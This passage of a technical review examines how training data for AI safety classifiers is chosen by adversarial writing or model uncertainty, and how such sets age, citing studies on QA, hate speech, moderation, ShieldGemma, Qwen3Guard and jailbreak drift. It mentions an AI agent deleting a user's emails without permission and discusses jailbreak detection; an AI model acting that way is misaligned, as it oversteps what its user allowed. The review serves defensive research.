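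The order changed when RoBERTa also trained on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions, a setup closer to that of a developer who already has ordinary data. RoBERTa scored 26.7 with SQuAD alone, 42.4 with the BiDAF set added and 45.9 with its own set added. The older BiDAF set still gave 82% of the gain from RoBERTa's own set, and neither set lowered the score on SQuAD. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa overfits to the hardest questions when it trains on them alone.

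BiDAF learned almost nothing from questions written to fool it. After training on 10,000 questions it had answered wrongly, it scored 11.6 on new ones, lower than the 15.7 it reached after training on ordinary questions. In active learning, the model that selects the data usually benefits most, but here stronger later models benefited more. Attacks that are too difficult for one guard model to learn from may still be useful for training a more capable one.

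Some of the errors were due to chance in a single training run. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same data with different random seeds, it gave exactly the right answer to 16% of the test questions that the original model had answered incorrectly.

The BiDAF questions had also become an easier test, since RoBERTa scored 64.3 on them after training on SQuAD alone. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) reports that other adversarial test sets have become easier too, including one called TrickMe, whose difficulty dropped sharply over four years. But training on the BiDAF questions improved RoBERTa a great deal, so a set can lose its value as a test and still be useful for training.

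### Adversarial and ordinary writing compared

Different people wrote the SQuAD questions years earlier, which could account for some of these differences. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed that problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, one tried to fool ELECTRA, and one wrote questions with no model involved, all from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. RoBERTa was not used in the collection, so it can stand in for a later model.

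The results depended on the test set. On Bartolo and colleagues' questions that had fooled RoBERTa, a newly trained RoBERTa answered 21.9% exactly right after training on 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on the same number of ordinary questions. On 11 of 12 other question-answering datasets, training on the adversarial questions gave lower scores than training on the ordinary ones, often by around ten points. The exception was DROP, whose question writers also had to fool a model. Adding 23,100 ordinary questions to both training sets left the count at 11 of 12.

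BERT, the model the workers had been trying to fool, did worse on all 12 datasets when trained on the adversarial set, so the change of model did not cause this loss. A more likely cause is that workers avoided the kinds of questions BERT answered well. In the held-out data, 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary questions. A set made only of one model's failures leaves out much of what a later model will need to handle.

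Kaushik and colleagues then tested whether a question had to fool the model to be useful. For each passage, they drew the same number of questions at random from everything the adversarial group had written, including failed attempts. RoBERTa did better on all 12 datasets when trained on this mixture than when trained on the successes alone, and about equally well on the adversarial tests. A developer who pays people to attack a guard should therefore keep the failed attacks too.

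If a random draw from sessions where people tried to trick a model works at least as well as only the examples that fooled it, most of the value comes from how people write in those sessions, and whether each example fooled the model adds little. Good transfer of adversarial data to later models is therefore weak evidence that a set chosen by a model's scores would transfer. These experiments also didn't train separate models on confident errors and near misses, which would have tested the scores more directly.

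### Twenty rounds

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) covers 20 rounds of data collection for natural language inference, in which a model judges whether a sentence follows from a passage. One group of crowdworkers wrote sentences without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences about the same ten passages, and roughly 7,000 per group passed checking.

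The final test used almost 1,000 examples that researchers had written without a model, so it didn't favour adversarial data by design. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, a RoBERTa trained on data written to fool the updated model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data. Jelenić and colleagues' transferred sets also compared worst with random sets when the transferred sets were small.

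Wallace and colleagues knew of Lowell and colleagues' results and worried that adversarial data might be just as tied to one model, so they also trained ALBERT, a newer and stronger transformer, on each of the three sets. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the data written against the fixed RoBERTa, and 85.8% with the data written against the updated one. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the updated model's data than with ordinary data, so the advantage of that data shrank when the model changed but did not disappear.

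The benefit didn't extend beyond the ten passages. On two standard test sets about other material, models trained on any of the three sets did about as well as the original RoBERTa. Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still considered the adversarial examples better value in the long run, because ordinary data soon stopped improving the model.

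Language models can now write these examples. In *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a Llama 4 model writes candidate examples and the system keeps those that RoBERTa gets wrong. It groups the errors by type and learns which types are most worth training on. Training this way raised RoBERTa's accuracy on ANLI, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool earlier models, from 75.0% to 81.0%. Training on about 685,000 synthetic examples that didn't target its weaknesses raised it only to 77.1%. Kazoom and colleagues also report good fact-checking results for newer models such as Qwen3-0.6B, but they don't compare training on a model's own errors with training on another model's.

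Their system keeps an example only if three other language models all give it the intended label. This could be a problem for a guard, because if even one of the three makes the same confident mistake as the guard about an attack, it will label the attack harmless and the system will discard the example.

### Four rounds of hate speech

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, applied the method to a safety task. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The target was always a RoBERTa classifier, retrained between rounds. The first version was trained on 11 public datasets, and 54.7% of the first-round entries fooled it. By the fourth round, only 27.7% fooled the latest version. The researchers also kept the entries that did not fool the model, a choice that Kaushik and colleagues' results support.

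Annotators made half the entries in rounds two to four by editing other entries to reverse the label with as few changes as possible, for example by replacing a targeted group with "the local council". They made these edits without seeing the model's answers.

The classifier improved from 60% to 95% on HateCheck, a separate collection of 3,728 short test cases. The test was not fully independent because the researchers had given annotators a list of model weaknesses similar to those HateCheck covers.

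Vidgen and colleagues also trained a new RoBERTa on each round's data alone. The table shows the average of each model's F1 scores for hateful and harmless text.

| Trained on | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

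A model trained on second-round data did better on the fourth-round test than one trained on fourth-round data. Among the last three rounds, there is no sign that entries written to fool an earlier version of the classifier were less useful. Models trained on first-round data did poorly on later tests, but the first round contained no edited copies, which make up about half of each later test.

These versions differed only in their training data, so the experiment doesn't test a change of architecture or pretraining. Vidgen and colleagues also had no comparison group that wrote hate speech without trying to fool a model, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from targeting the model's mistakes and how much from having many more hateful examples.

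The results were less favourable on real posts. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested the four stored classifiers on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The classifier trained on the fewest adversarial examples had the highest average F1 score, 0.598, while the other three scored between 0.553 and 0.592. This agrees with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that adversarial data help mainly with adversarial tests, although the Reddit test used the old classifiers, not new models trained on the old data.

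*PersonaHate* (2026) shows that newer data can still improve a trained classifier. Further training on hate speech generated by language models raised the average F1 of LFTW-RoBERTa, apparently a classifier from *Learning from the Worst*, from 75.2% to 77.3%. A developer with an old adversarial set needs the opposite test, in which a new model trains on the old data. That test would have to include plenty of ordinary traffic, because a guard could get better at catching deliberate attacks without judging everyday messages any better.

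## Moderation classifiers trained on uncertainty-selected data

Several companies have described how they chose training data for their moderation classifiers, and in one case Google used an older model's uncertainty to choose data for newer models. These accounts show that selection can find far more harmful text than random sampling. But none of the companies reports training a different model on both a selected set and a random set of the same size, so it's unclear whether a later model learns more from the selected set.

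### OpenAI's three streams

OpenAI's moderation classifier scores text in eight categories, including sexual content, self-harm and hateful threats. Some of these are very rare in real use. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. To find more, they had the current classifier score a large random sample of production traffic. Three streams then picked texts from it for people to label:

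- The random stream kept part of the training data similar to ordinary traffic.
- The high-score stream drew at random from texts that scored above a threshold in some category.
- The uncertainty stream took texts whose score in a category was closest to 0.5.

OpenAI adjusted the balance between the streams over time, depending on which categories most needed work.

The researchers tested the mixture by running the same training procedure twice, once with all three streams and once with random sampling alone. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public texts. In each of three rounds, the latest classifier scored 500,000 production texts, people labelled about 2,000 of them, and the researchers trained a new classifier on the enlarged set.

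About 40% of the texts picked by the mixture contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The table shows the expected number of examples in a batch of 2,000 for two of the categories.

| Category | Random sampling | Three-stream mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% (30 texts) | 25.53% (511 texts) |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% (fewer than 1) | 0.67% (13 texts) |

After three rounds, the mixture had improved the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) more than random sampling had in every category. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and AUPRC summarises the trade-off between them over every threshold. Unlike accuracy, AUPRC rises little when the classifier correctly passes the many easy harmless texts. The scores for the rarest categories may be imprecise,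 though. If the 5,500 production texts used for validation were drawn at random, only about five would have involved self-harm.

This is the only developer record with a random set of equal size, but it can't show how much the uncertainty stream contributed. Suppose the three streams supplied equal numbers of texts. For the overall share of undesired texts to reach 40%, the share in the uncertainty stream would have to be 27% if 90% of the high-score texts were undesired, or 67% if 50% were. Markov and colleagues called their strategy "quite simple" and planned more rigorous comparisons of selection methods. They had not tried selecting for diversity because it would have taken too much computing power.

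Each new classifier also had the same architecture as the one that had selected its data, so the experiment tests reuse only across retrained versions of one design. By the end, OpenAI had about 6,000 selected texts and 6,000 random ones, all labelled, and could have trained any later model on each set without labelling more data.

The extra harmful examples should still help a later model. But a text the old classifier confidently scored as harmless could enter the set only through the random stream. If that stream supplied a third of each batch, such a text had about a 1 in 750 chance of reaching a labeller. OpenAI also made the combined selection more varied by weighting each group of texts in proportion to the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another got only ten times the weight. Correcting the set for a later model would require a record of those adjustments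 as well as of the streams.

### An older Gemma selects for newer ones

Google's ShieldGemma guard models are the closest real case to using an older model to select training data for its successors. Google selected texts using Gemma 1's uncertainty scores, then trained Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on them (*ShieldGemma*, 2024).

Most of the pool was synthetic. Language models wrote 100,000 examples, half of them user prompts and half prompts paired with responses, and then another 20,000 meant to be more varied or more difficult. Google added 14,000 examples from Anthropic's published conversations. An algorithm called Cluster-Margin cut these 134,000 examples to 15,000:

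1. BERT converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.
2. A clustering algorithm groups texts whose embeddings are close.
3. Gemma 1 estimates the probability $p$ that each text violates any of the policies. The texts with the smallest margin, which Google defines as $|p-0.5|$, go forward.
4. Google also keeps 10% of the high-margin examples, in case Gemma 1 was confidently wrong about some of them.
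5. The algorithm goes round the clusters, taking one text from each in turn, until it has enough.

Three people then rated each text, and the majority decided the label. Google used 10,500 of the texts for training and 4,500 for testing.

*Batch Active Learning at Scale* (Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Cluster-Margin. In that version, step 5 starts with the smallest cluster and works up, dropping each cluster when it runs out. Suppose the uncertain texts fall into clusters of 2, 5 and 200, and a developer can label nine. The algorithm takes two from the smallest cluster, four from the middle one and three from the largest. A random draw from the same uncertain texts would probably take eight or nine from the largest, which might be 200 rewordings of one question. BADGE also spreads its choices, but it has to repeat the computation for this in every round, while Cluster-Margin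 groups the pool only once.

Citovsky and colleagues compared their method, Cluster-Margin, with random selection on nine million training images. Cluster-Margin matched random selection's best score with 52% as many labels when using batches of 100,000 labels, and with 35% as many when using batches of a million. But the network they trained also calculated the embeddings and margins used to select the images, whereas Google used BERT to group the texts and Gemma 1 to score them, then trained Gemma 2 on them. The favourable comparison with random selection therefore involved images rather than text, and no change of model.

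The table gives AUPRC for each size of ShieldGemma. The internal tests use the 4,500 held-out texts. OpenAI's moderation test set and ToxicChat, a collection of prompts to a chatbot, come from outside Google.

| Model | Internal prompts | Internal responses | OpenAI moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.887 | 0.802 | 0.887 | 0.778 |
| 9 billion | 0.894 | 0.817 | 0.907 | 0.782 |
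| 27 billion | 0.883 | 0.806 | 0.886 | 0.811 |

The training set clearly suited more than one size of model. The two larger models averaged one to two points higher than the smallest on the outside tests, and all three scored nearly the same on the internal tests. But these scores don't establish that Gemma 1's selection was better than a random one, because the paper gives no result for a Gemma 2 model trained on 10,500 random texts from the same pool. It also doesn't compare Gemma 1's selection with one based on Gemma 2's uncertainty, or test whether Gemma 1's selection would have helped Gemma 1 itself.

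The first Llama Guard is a rough stand-in for a model trained on the random set. Google matched the size of ShieldGemma's training set to Llama Guard's, and Meta did not describe choosing Llama Guard's texts by uncertainty. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma beat Llama Guard by an average of 10.8 points on the two outside tests, but the two also differed in base model, source texts, labels and policy, any of which could explain the gap.

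A random set might have done well here. Google started from a pool that language models had largely written to be adversarial, so a random draw from it would presumably have contained plenty of harmful text too. About 41% of the 4,500 test texts violated a policy, but this is weaker evidence that selection helped than the enrichment OpenAI achieved starting from ordinary traffic. Cluster-Margin also kept one text in nine, which is far less selective than picking 2,000 texts from 500,000 and left less room to improve on a random set.

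The 4,500 texts in the internal test passed through the same selection as the training texts, so most are texts that Gemma 1 found uncertain. A guard trained on random data might do worse on them but better on everyday prompts. A fair comparison would need a test set drawn at random from the pool or, better, from real traffic.

### Training on the old guard's mistakes

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's next guard model, which classifies images. Its developers generated image descriptions that ShieldGemma 1 wrongly flagged or wrongly passed, as judged by a much larger Gemini model. They turned those descriptions into images and added them to the training data for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. Gemini supplied the training labels. The developers therefore selected this data using the earlier guard's errors rather than its uncertainty, and the new guard belonged to a later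 model generation and classified images instead of text.

The developers also trained the new guard without these images. The table compares the two versions on an internal test with about 500 images per policy.

| Policy | F1 with the old guard's mistakes | F1 without them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 93.7 | 91.3 |
| Violence | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.6 | 88.6 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For violence, precision rose from 76.1% to 80.3% and recall from 89.6% to 90.4%. The test had about 160 violent images, so this means roughly ten fewer false alarms and one more violent image caught.

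Of the developers' records, this comes closest to showing that an older classifier's weaknesses can help identify useful training data for a newer one. But removing the images also shrank the training set, and there was no control using the same number of images made from ordinary descriptions, chosen without checking whether ShieldGemma 1 misclassified them. Kaushik and colleagues' experiments are a good reason to run that control, because the questions that failed to fool their model turned out to be worth keeping.

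### Fewer than 500 ads instead of 100,000

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), a post from Google's advertising team, reports cutting the data needed to train a classifier of unsafe ads from 100,000 examples to fewer than 500. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger production models, for which the post gives no detailed results.

The method looks for the boundary between classes without using an uncertainty score. A language model given at most a few examples first labels each ad as, say, clickbait or benign. The system clusters the two groups separately, then picks pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels from places where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one. Experts label both ads in each pair. If there are too many pairs, the system favours those that cover more of the space. The method resembles uncertainty sampling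 because the model is probably unsure about such pairs, but it also resembles BADGE because the pairs come from all along the boundary.

Some of the experts' labels, chosen at random, go to training and the rest go to evaluation. The newly trained model then starts the next round, and the rounds continue until the model's agreement with the experts stops improving.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance the same way as the error-consistency formula given earlier. They tested two Gemini Nano models on two tasks, one of which was harder for experts to agree on. The baseline for each was about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers.

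| Model | Task | Crowdworkers' labels | Curated expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Nano-2 (3.25 billion) | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

If the experts and the model each call 40% of ads clickbait, they would agree on 52% of ads by chance. A kappa of 0.36 then means they agree on about 69% of ads, and a kappa of 0.56 means about 79%. At the same 40% rate, the experts' kappa of 0.81 with one another on the easier task would mean about 91% agreement.

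The experiment matched the performance of 100,000 labels with only a few hundred, but it changed at least three things together. Experts replaced crowdworkers, whose labels had a kappa of only 0.59 with the experts' on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The share of unsafe ads rose from about 5% to about 40%. The ads were also selected by the algorithm instead of by random sampling. Krause and Chang say that in their experience the method reliably beats crowdsourced data only when label quality exceeds a kappa of 0.8. To isolate the effect of selection, they would have needed the same experts to label about 400 random ads. At the 5% rate in the crowdsourced data, only about 20 of those would be unsafe, so a fair test might also need a random set with balanced classes.

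The evaluation also favours the curated models. It uses ads from the same selection, and about 40% of these are unsafe, compared with about 5% of the baseline models' training data. Because of this difference, the baseline models may well flag too few unsafe ads in the test. In production, where fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, the curated models may raise too many false alarms, which the kappa scores don't measure.

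Krause and Chang say that each model went through several rounds of curation. With two models and two tasks, the experiment could easily have tested transfer, but they report no test in which one model trained on ads selected with the other. They give the size of the curated set for each task but not for each model, so it isn't clear how much the two models' sets overlapped. Nano-1 gained almost nothing in quality from the expert labels, while Nano-2 gained a lot, a difference that would matter to anyone planning to reuse such a set. A developer who had tried the method only on Nano-1, the smaller model, could have concluded that the curated ads were no better than the crowdsourced ones. Bartolo and colleagues saw something similar with BiDAF, which learned little from questions that helped stronger models a great deal.

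### Labels that depend on a model's boundary

In Qwen3Guard, the models' disagreement changed the labels and played no part in choosing which texts to label. The Qwen team already had labels for its samples, many from large Qwen models that voted on each text, and wanted to find the ones that belonged in the "controversial" class. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it went about it as follows:

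1. The team splits the data into two halves, A and B.
2. On half A, it trains a strict model, which tends to answer "unsafe", and a loose model, which tends to answer "safe".
3. Both models label half B. Where their verdicts conflict, the text becomes "controversial".
4. The team repeats the process with the halves swapped.

The strict and loose models differ in the mix of safe and unsafe examples they train on. The technical report says that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then contradicts this by saying that the strict models received extra safe examples. The first statement is more plausible, since training on more safe examples should make a model more likely to classify text as safe.

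Splitting the data prevents a model from classifying texts it has already memorised. OpenAI used a similar split to find labelling errors. When a model trained on one half disagreed with a label in the other, OpenAI flagged the text, then audited a random sample of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged texts. The Qwen team instead treated such disagreements as a property of the text.

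The finished guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. The table gives F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version.

| Test | Two labels only | Third label, strict mode | Third label, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

Either mode can do much better or much worse than a guard with two labels. The gain comes from choosing the mode that suits each test's policy. A guard with two labels could do something similar if its developer moved the threshold, flagging texts that score above 0.2 for a strict policy or above 0.8 for a loose one. The comparison doesn't test this, so it is hard to tell how much the third label adds.

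Using disagreement this way poses a different risk to later models than uncertainty sampling does. If an old guard model's uncertainty decided only which texts people labelled, the labels can still be right. Here the disagreement between temporary models became the label, so a later model trained on it learns where those models differed, even on texts that people would have found clearly safe. The developer would have to relabel the controversial texts to fix this, because adding random examples wouldn't correct the existing labels.

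The Qwen team used something closer to uncertainty sampling when it trained an assistant to respond safely. Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses to each harmful prompt in a public collection, and the team dropped every prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. It then trained the same model on the remaining prompts. About 13,700 remained when the model reasoned before answering and 6,700 when it didn't, so even one model can yield sets of very different sizes from the same prompts. The team reports no comparison with random prompts.

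### Difficult examples in a set that already has labels

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, NVIDIA researchers Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write out its reasoning before giving a safety verdict. They then had the trained model answer each example in its training set, WildGuardMix, four times. It was right all four times on 85% of the examples. They counted the examples it got right two or three times as difficult. They describe this selection as based on "model disagreement", though all the answers came from one model. They added extra copies of the difficult examples to the original training set and trained the model again.

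Counting the guard's right answers requires correct labels, so a developer couldn't use this method to decide what to label. Four answers per prompt also give only a coarse measure of difficulty. A prompt counts as difficult if the guard gets it right exactly two or three times out of four. The chance of that is about one in three for a prompt the guard gets right nine times in ten, and about 5% for a prompt it gets right one time in ten. The method is meant to separate hard examples from mislabelled ones, but like uncertainty sampling, it mostly leaves out the guard's confident mistakes.

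The second round of training raised the average F1 score on safety tests from 0.841 to 0.848, which Sreedhar and colleagues call a small but consistent gain. The gain may come from the additional training rather than from the difficult examples. The obvious control is a second round with the same number of random examples, which would have needed no new labels because all of WildGuardMix was already labeled. The same base model scored 0.846 or 0.847 without extra difficult examples when the researchers trained it to answer both with and without reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples lowered the overall score.

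The same study does test random subsets in another experiment. The researchers drew four at each of several sizes and trained a separate guard on each, and these guards did very well.

| Random training examples | Average F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.005 |

Training on the whole set gave a score of 0.841. A guard of this kind trained on 5,000 random examples therefore had almost nothing to gain from more of the same data, and selecting the 5,000 more carefully could hardly have improved its results on these tests. There was more room for improvement at 500 examples, where random draws also differed more from one another. However, WildGuardMix is a curated safety collection, and a random draw from live traffic would contain far fewer harmful prompts.

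In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, random prompts also did about as well as selected ones in preference-training tests, which included harmlessness. Selection was no better than random choice at preventing a decline in the models' general abilities. Without the random prompts for comparison, the researchers might have credited the selection method with improvements that training on almost any prompts would have produced.

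## How safety data age however they were chosen

A guard trained on an old selected set may do badly for reasons unrelated to the selection. Policies change and users ask for new things, so a random set from the same pool would go out of date too. A developer who kept both sets could separate the effects of age and selection by training a new guard on each. In a hypothetical test, the guard trained on the selected set catches 85% of harmful prompts from the year of collection, and the guard trained on the random set catches 82%. On prompts from two years later, they catch 78% and 75%. Both drop seven points, so the whole decline is due to age. If the first guard had dropped to 74% instead, the extra four points would be due to selection.

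No published study appears to have run this test on safety data. Most research on how datasets age covers sets that were not chosen by a model's uncertainty, so it can help estimate the seven points but not the four.

### Old sets in new guards

Developers still train guards on public sets that are one to three years old. LR-Guard, the guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, has three versions, one trained on AEGIS 2.0 (2025), one on ToxicChat (2023), and one on WildGuardMix, released with *WildGuard* (2024). The table gives F1 scores for unsafe prompts.

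| Guard | AEGIS 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 77.3 | 76.8 | not given |
| Earlier guard trained on the same set as the test | 86.8 | 88.9 | 82.2 |
| LR-Guard trained on AEGIS 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| LR-Guard trained on ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test, the LR-Guard trained on the matching set did about as well as the earlier guard or slightly better. LR-Guard also learns from a teacher model's reasoning, which is a more likely cause of the gain on AEGIS 2.0 than a newer base model, because both guards there use Llama 3.1 8B.

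These scores are weak evidence about ageing. Each test is a held-out part of the training set, with labels made at the same time under the same policy. If the training labels go out of date, the test labels do too, so the score doesn't fall. When the training and test data came from different sets, LR-Guard scored 6 to 15 points lower.

One fixed set can also suit different architectures. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained three models on the same 127,465 examples, drawn from several public sets, including WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. The average F1 was 82.9 for ModernBERT, 81.4 for Llama 3.2 1B and 80.0 for T5. The written reasoning that came with the examples carried over less well than the labels. When Llama and T5 had to produce it before their verdicts, Llama's score hardly changed but T5's fell to 73.0. Na gives this drop little weight, attributing it to the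 way T5 generates text.

Licences explain part of the reuse. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents its set as the first of its kind that companies can freely train on. GPT-4 wrote 85% of WildGuardMix's training data, which limits commercial use. A public set also comes with older guards' scores to compare against. Two of LR-Guard's authors had earlier annotated the unsafe phrases in all three sets, and LR-Guard needed these annotations for its training. These are good reasons to use a set, but they are about convenience. To show that an old set works better than a fresh one, a developer would have to label a fresh set of the same size, train the same model on each, and test both on current traffic.

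The closest comparison to that was made when ToxicChat was new. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa either on prompts that people had sent to a chatbot in March and April 2023 or on older collections of toxic text. On held-out chatbot prompts, the F1 score was 72.1 with the new set and 42.7 with six older sets combined. The best single older set, which contained abusive messages to chatbots, gave 51.6. The new set had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same two weeks and were labelled by the same people.

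A model also helped to choose what those labellers read. In the first stage, Google's Perspective classifier scored 7,599 prompts, and Lin and colleagues accepted the 4,668 with the lowest scores as harmless without reading them. They estimated from a trial that this would miss one toxic prompt in 48. So an older classifier's confidence shaped a safety set that developers still use, although, unlike in uncertainty sampling, the prompts it was confident about stayed in the set.

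### Changed definitions of harm

Developers who combine old sets often replace the labels. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that merging sets directly gives a guard inconsistent lessons, because each set follows its own rules. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, gathered 1,918,565 prompts and responses from existing safety sources and relabelled them for the same reason:

1. GLM-5.1, a recent language model, labels every example again.
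2. If the new label matches the old one, the example stays.
3. If it doesn't, GLM-5.1 labels the example three more times.
4. If all three runs agree on a correction, experts either confirm it or discard the example.
5. If the runs disagree with one another, the example becomes "borderline".

This left 1,121,574 examples, or 58%. Balancing the labels and types of harm then reduced the set to 811,897.

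Liu and colleagues don't report how often GLM-5.1 disputed an old label. If the procedure discards only disputed examples, as described, the rate must be above 41%. But experts would then have had to reject nearly 800,000 corrections by hand, so some other filter probably removed many of those examples. Liu and colleagues also didn't train the same guard on the original labels, so it isn't clear how much the relabelling helped.

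*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 20.9% of 48,218 text labels from public and private collections, 9,738 from violation to acceptable and only 341 the other way. Avinash and colleagues blame the original labelling, which often relied on keywords and ignored context, so many of the changed labels were wrong from the start rather than outdated.

Current models also label the same examples differently. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies relabel 32,460 examples from nine datasets, including AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. The three models gave the same verdict and categories of harm for 20,133 examples, and people had to settle the other 38%. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) say that annotators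 differ because they misunderstand the task, because the policy is unclear, or because they hold different values. Any of these can make a new label differ from an old one even when the definition of harm hasn't changed.

Changing the definition alone can still have a large effect. The strict and loose modes in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* use the same model on the same prompts, so the gaps of about 15 points between them on ToxicChat and Aegis come entirely from where the policy sets the boundary between safe and unsafe content.

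Some harms are missing from older definitions. Mo and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission, which may not count as unsafe under rules written for harmful text. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators choose "Other" for harms outside the listed categories and describe them in their own words. They later sorted these descriptions into nine extra categories, such as malware and manipulation. This approach makes the policy easier to extend, but a dataset can't contain examples of harms that nobody had encountered when it was built.

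A change of definition probably hurts a set chosen by uncertainty more than a random one. Suppose 5% of a pool is borderline and a new policy reverses half of the borderline labels. A random set of 200 prompts contains about ten borderline ones, so about five labels become wrong. If uncertainty sampling picked a set of 200 with 120 borderline prompts, 60 labels become wrong, or 30% of the set. Na found that ModernBERT coped well with random errors in its training labels, but these errors would all follow the old policy, and a guard could easily learn that policy from them. But the 120 prompts may be just the ones the developer needs to teach the new policy, once people relabel them.

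### Changed traffic and attacks

A training set can also age while all its labels remain correct. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) presents a dated collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. It assumes that a prompt's correct label never changes, so only the mix of prompts can vary. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. No model had picked the training data by uncertainty, so a randomly chosen set would also suffer this kind of decline.

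Piet and colleagues addressed this by retraining the detector each week on new prompts it had labelled itself. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% and worked as well as retraining on human labels. The method works only when attacks change gradually, because a detector that confidently labels a new kind of attack as harmless will then be retrained on that error. The test also covers only jailbreaks that people wrote for general use and shared, many of which stayed popular for months.

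Hate speech changes as well. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which classifiers did much worse on text written long before or after their training data.

Mo and colleagues relabelled all their data under a single set of definitions, then trained guards on seven of their nine sources and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. Llama Guard 3's F1 score for unsafe text fell from 90.5 on held-out examples from the seven training sources to 66.1 on the two unseen ones. The score for Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version fell from 91.3 to 36.9. Accuracy fell much less, from 88.2% to 84.8% for Llama Guard 3 and from 89.0% to 81.5% for Qwen3Guard, so part of the drop in F1 may come from harmful text being rarer in the unseen sources. Those sources are also older than most of the training data, so the result shows the effect of a change of source, and the passage of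 time may have a smaller effect.

Few studies test guards on prompts newer than their training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that ten guards all did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones, by very different amounts. But there were only 145 new prompts, and they may simply have been harder.

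Guards that check responses have a further problem, because the assistants they check also change. Ghosh and colleagues generated AEGIS 2.0's responses with Mistral 7B, an early model that went along with many harmful requests. Newer assistants usually refuse these requests, so the responses were partly out of date before the dataset was released and included too few refusals. To make up for this, the researchers had a newer model, Gemma 2 27B, write 5,200 refusals.

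### Changed ideas of a good answer

Refusal data can age in one more way, because developers may change their minds about what the assistant should reply. OpenAI did so in 2025. Its earlier models learned to judge the request: if a prompt seemed to ask for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, the model refused, and otherwise it answered in full. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how GPT-5 learned to judge its own answer instead. It has three ways to respond:

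- It answers directly if the request is harmless.
- It gives a "safe-completion", which stays general and leaves out usable detail, if the topic is restricted but not forbidden.
- It refuses with a brief reason and suggests alternatives if no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

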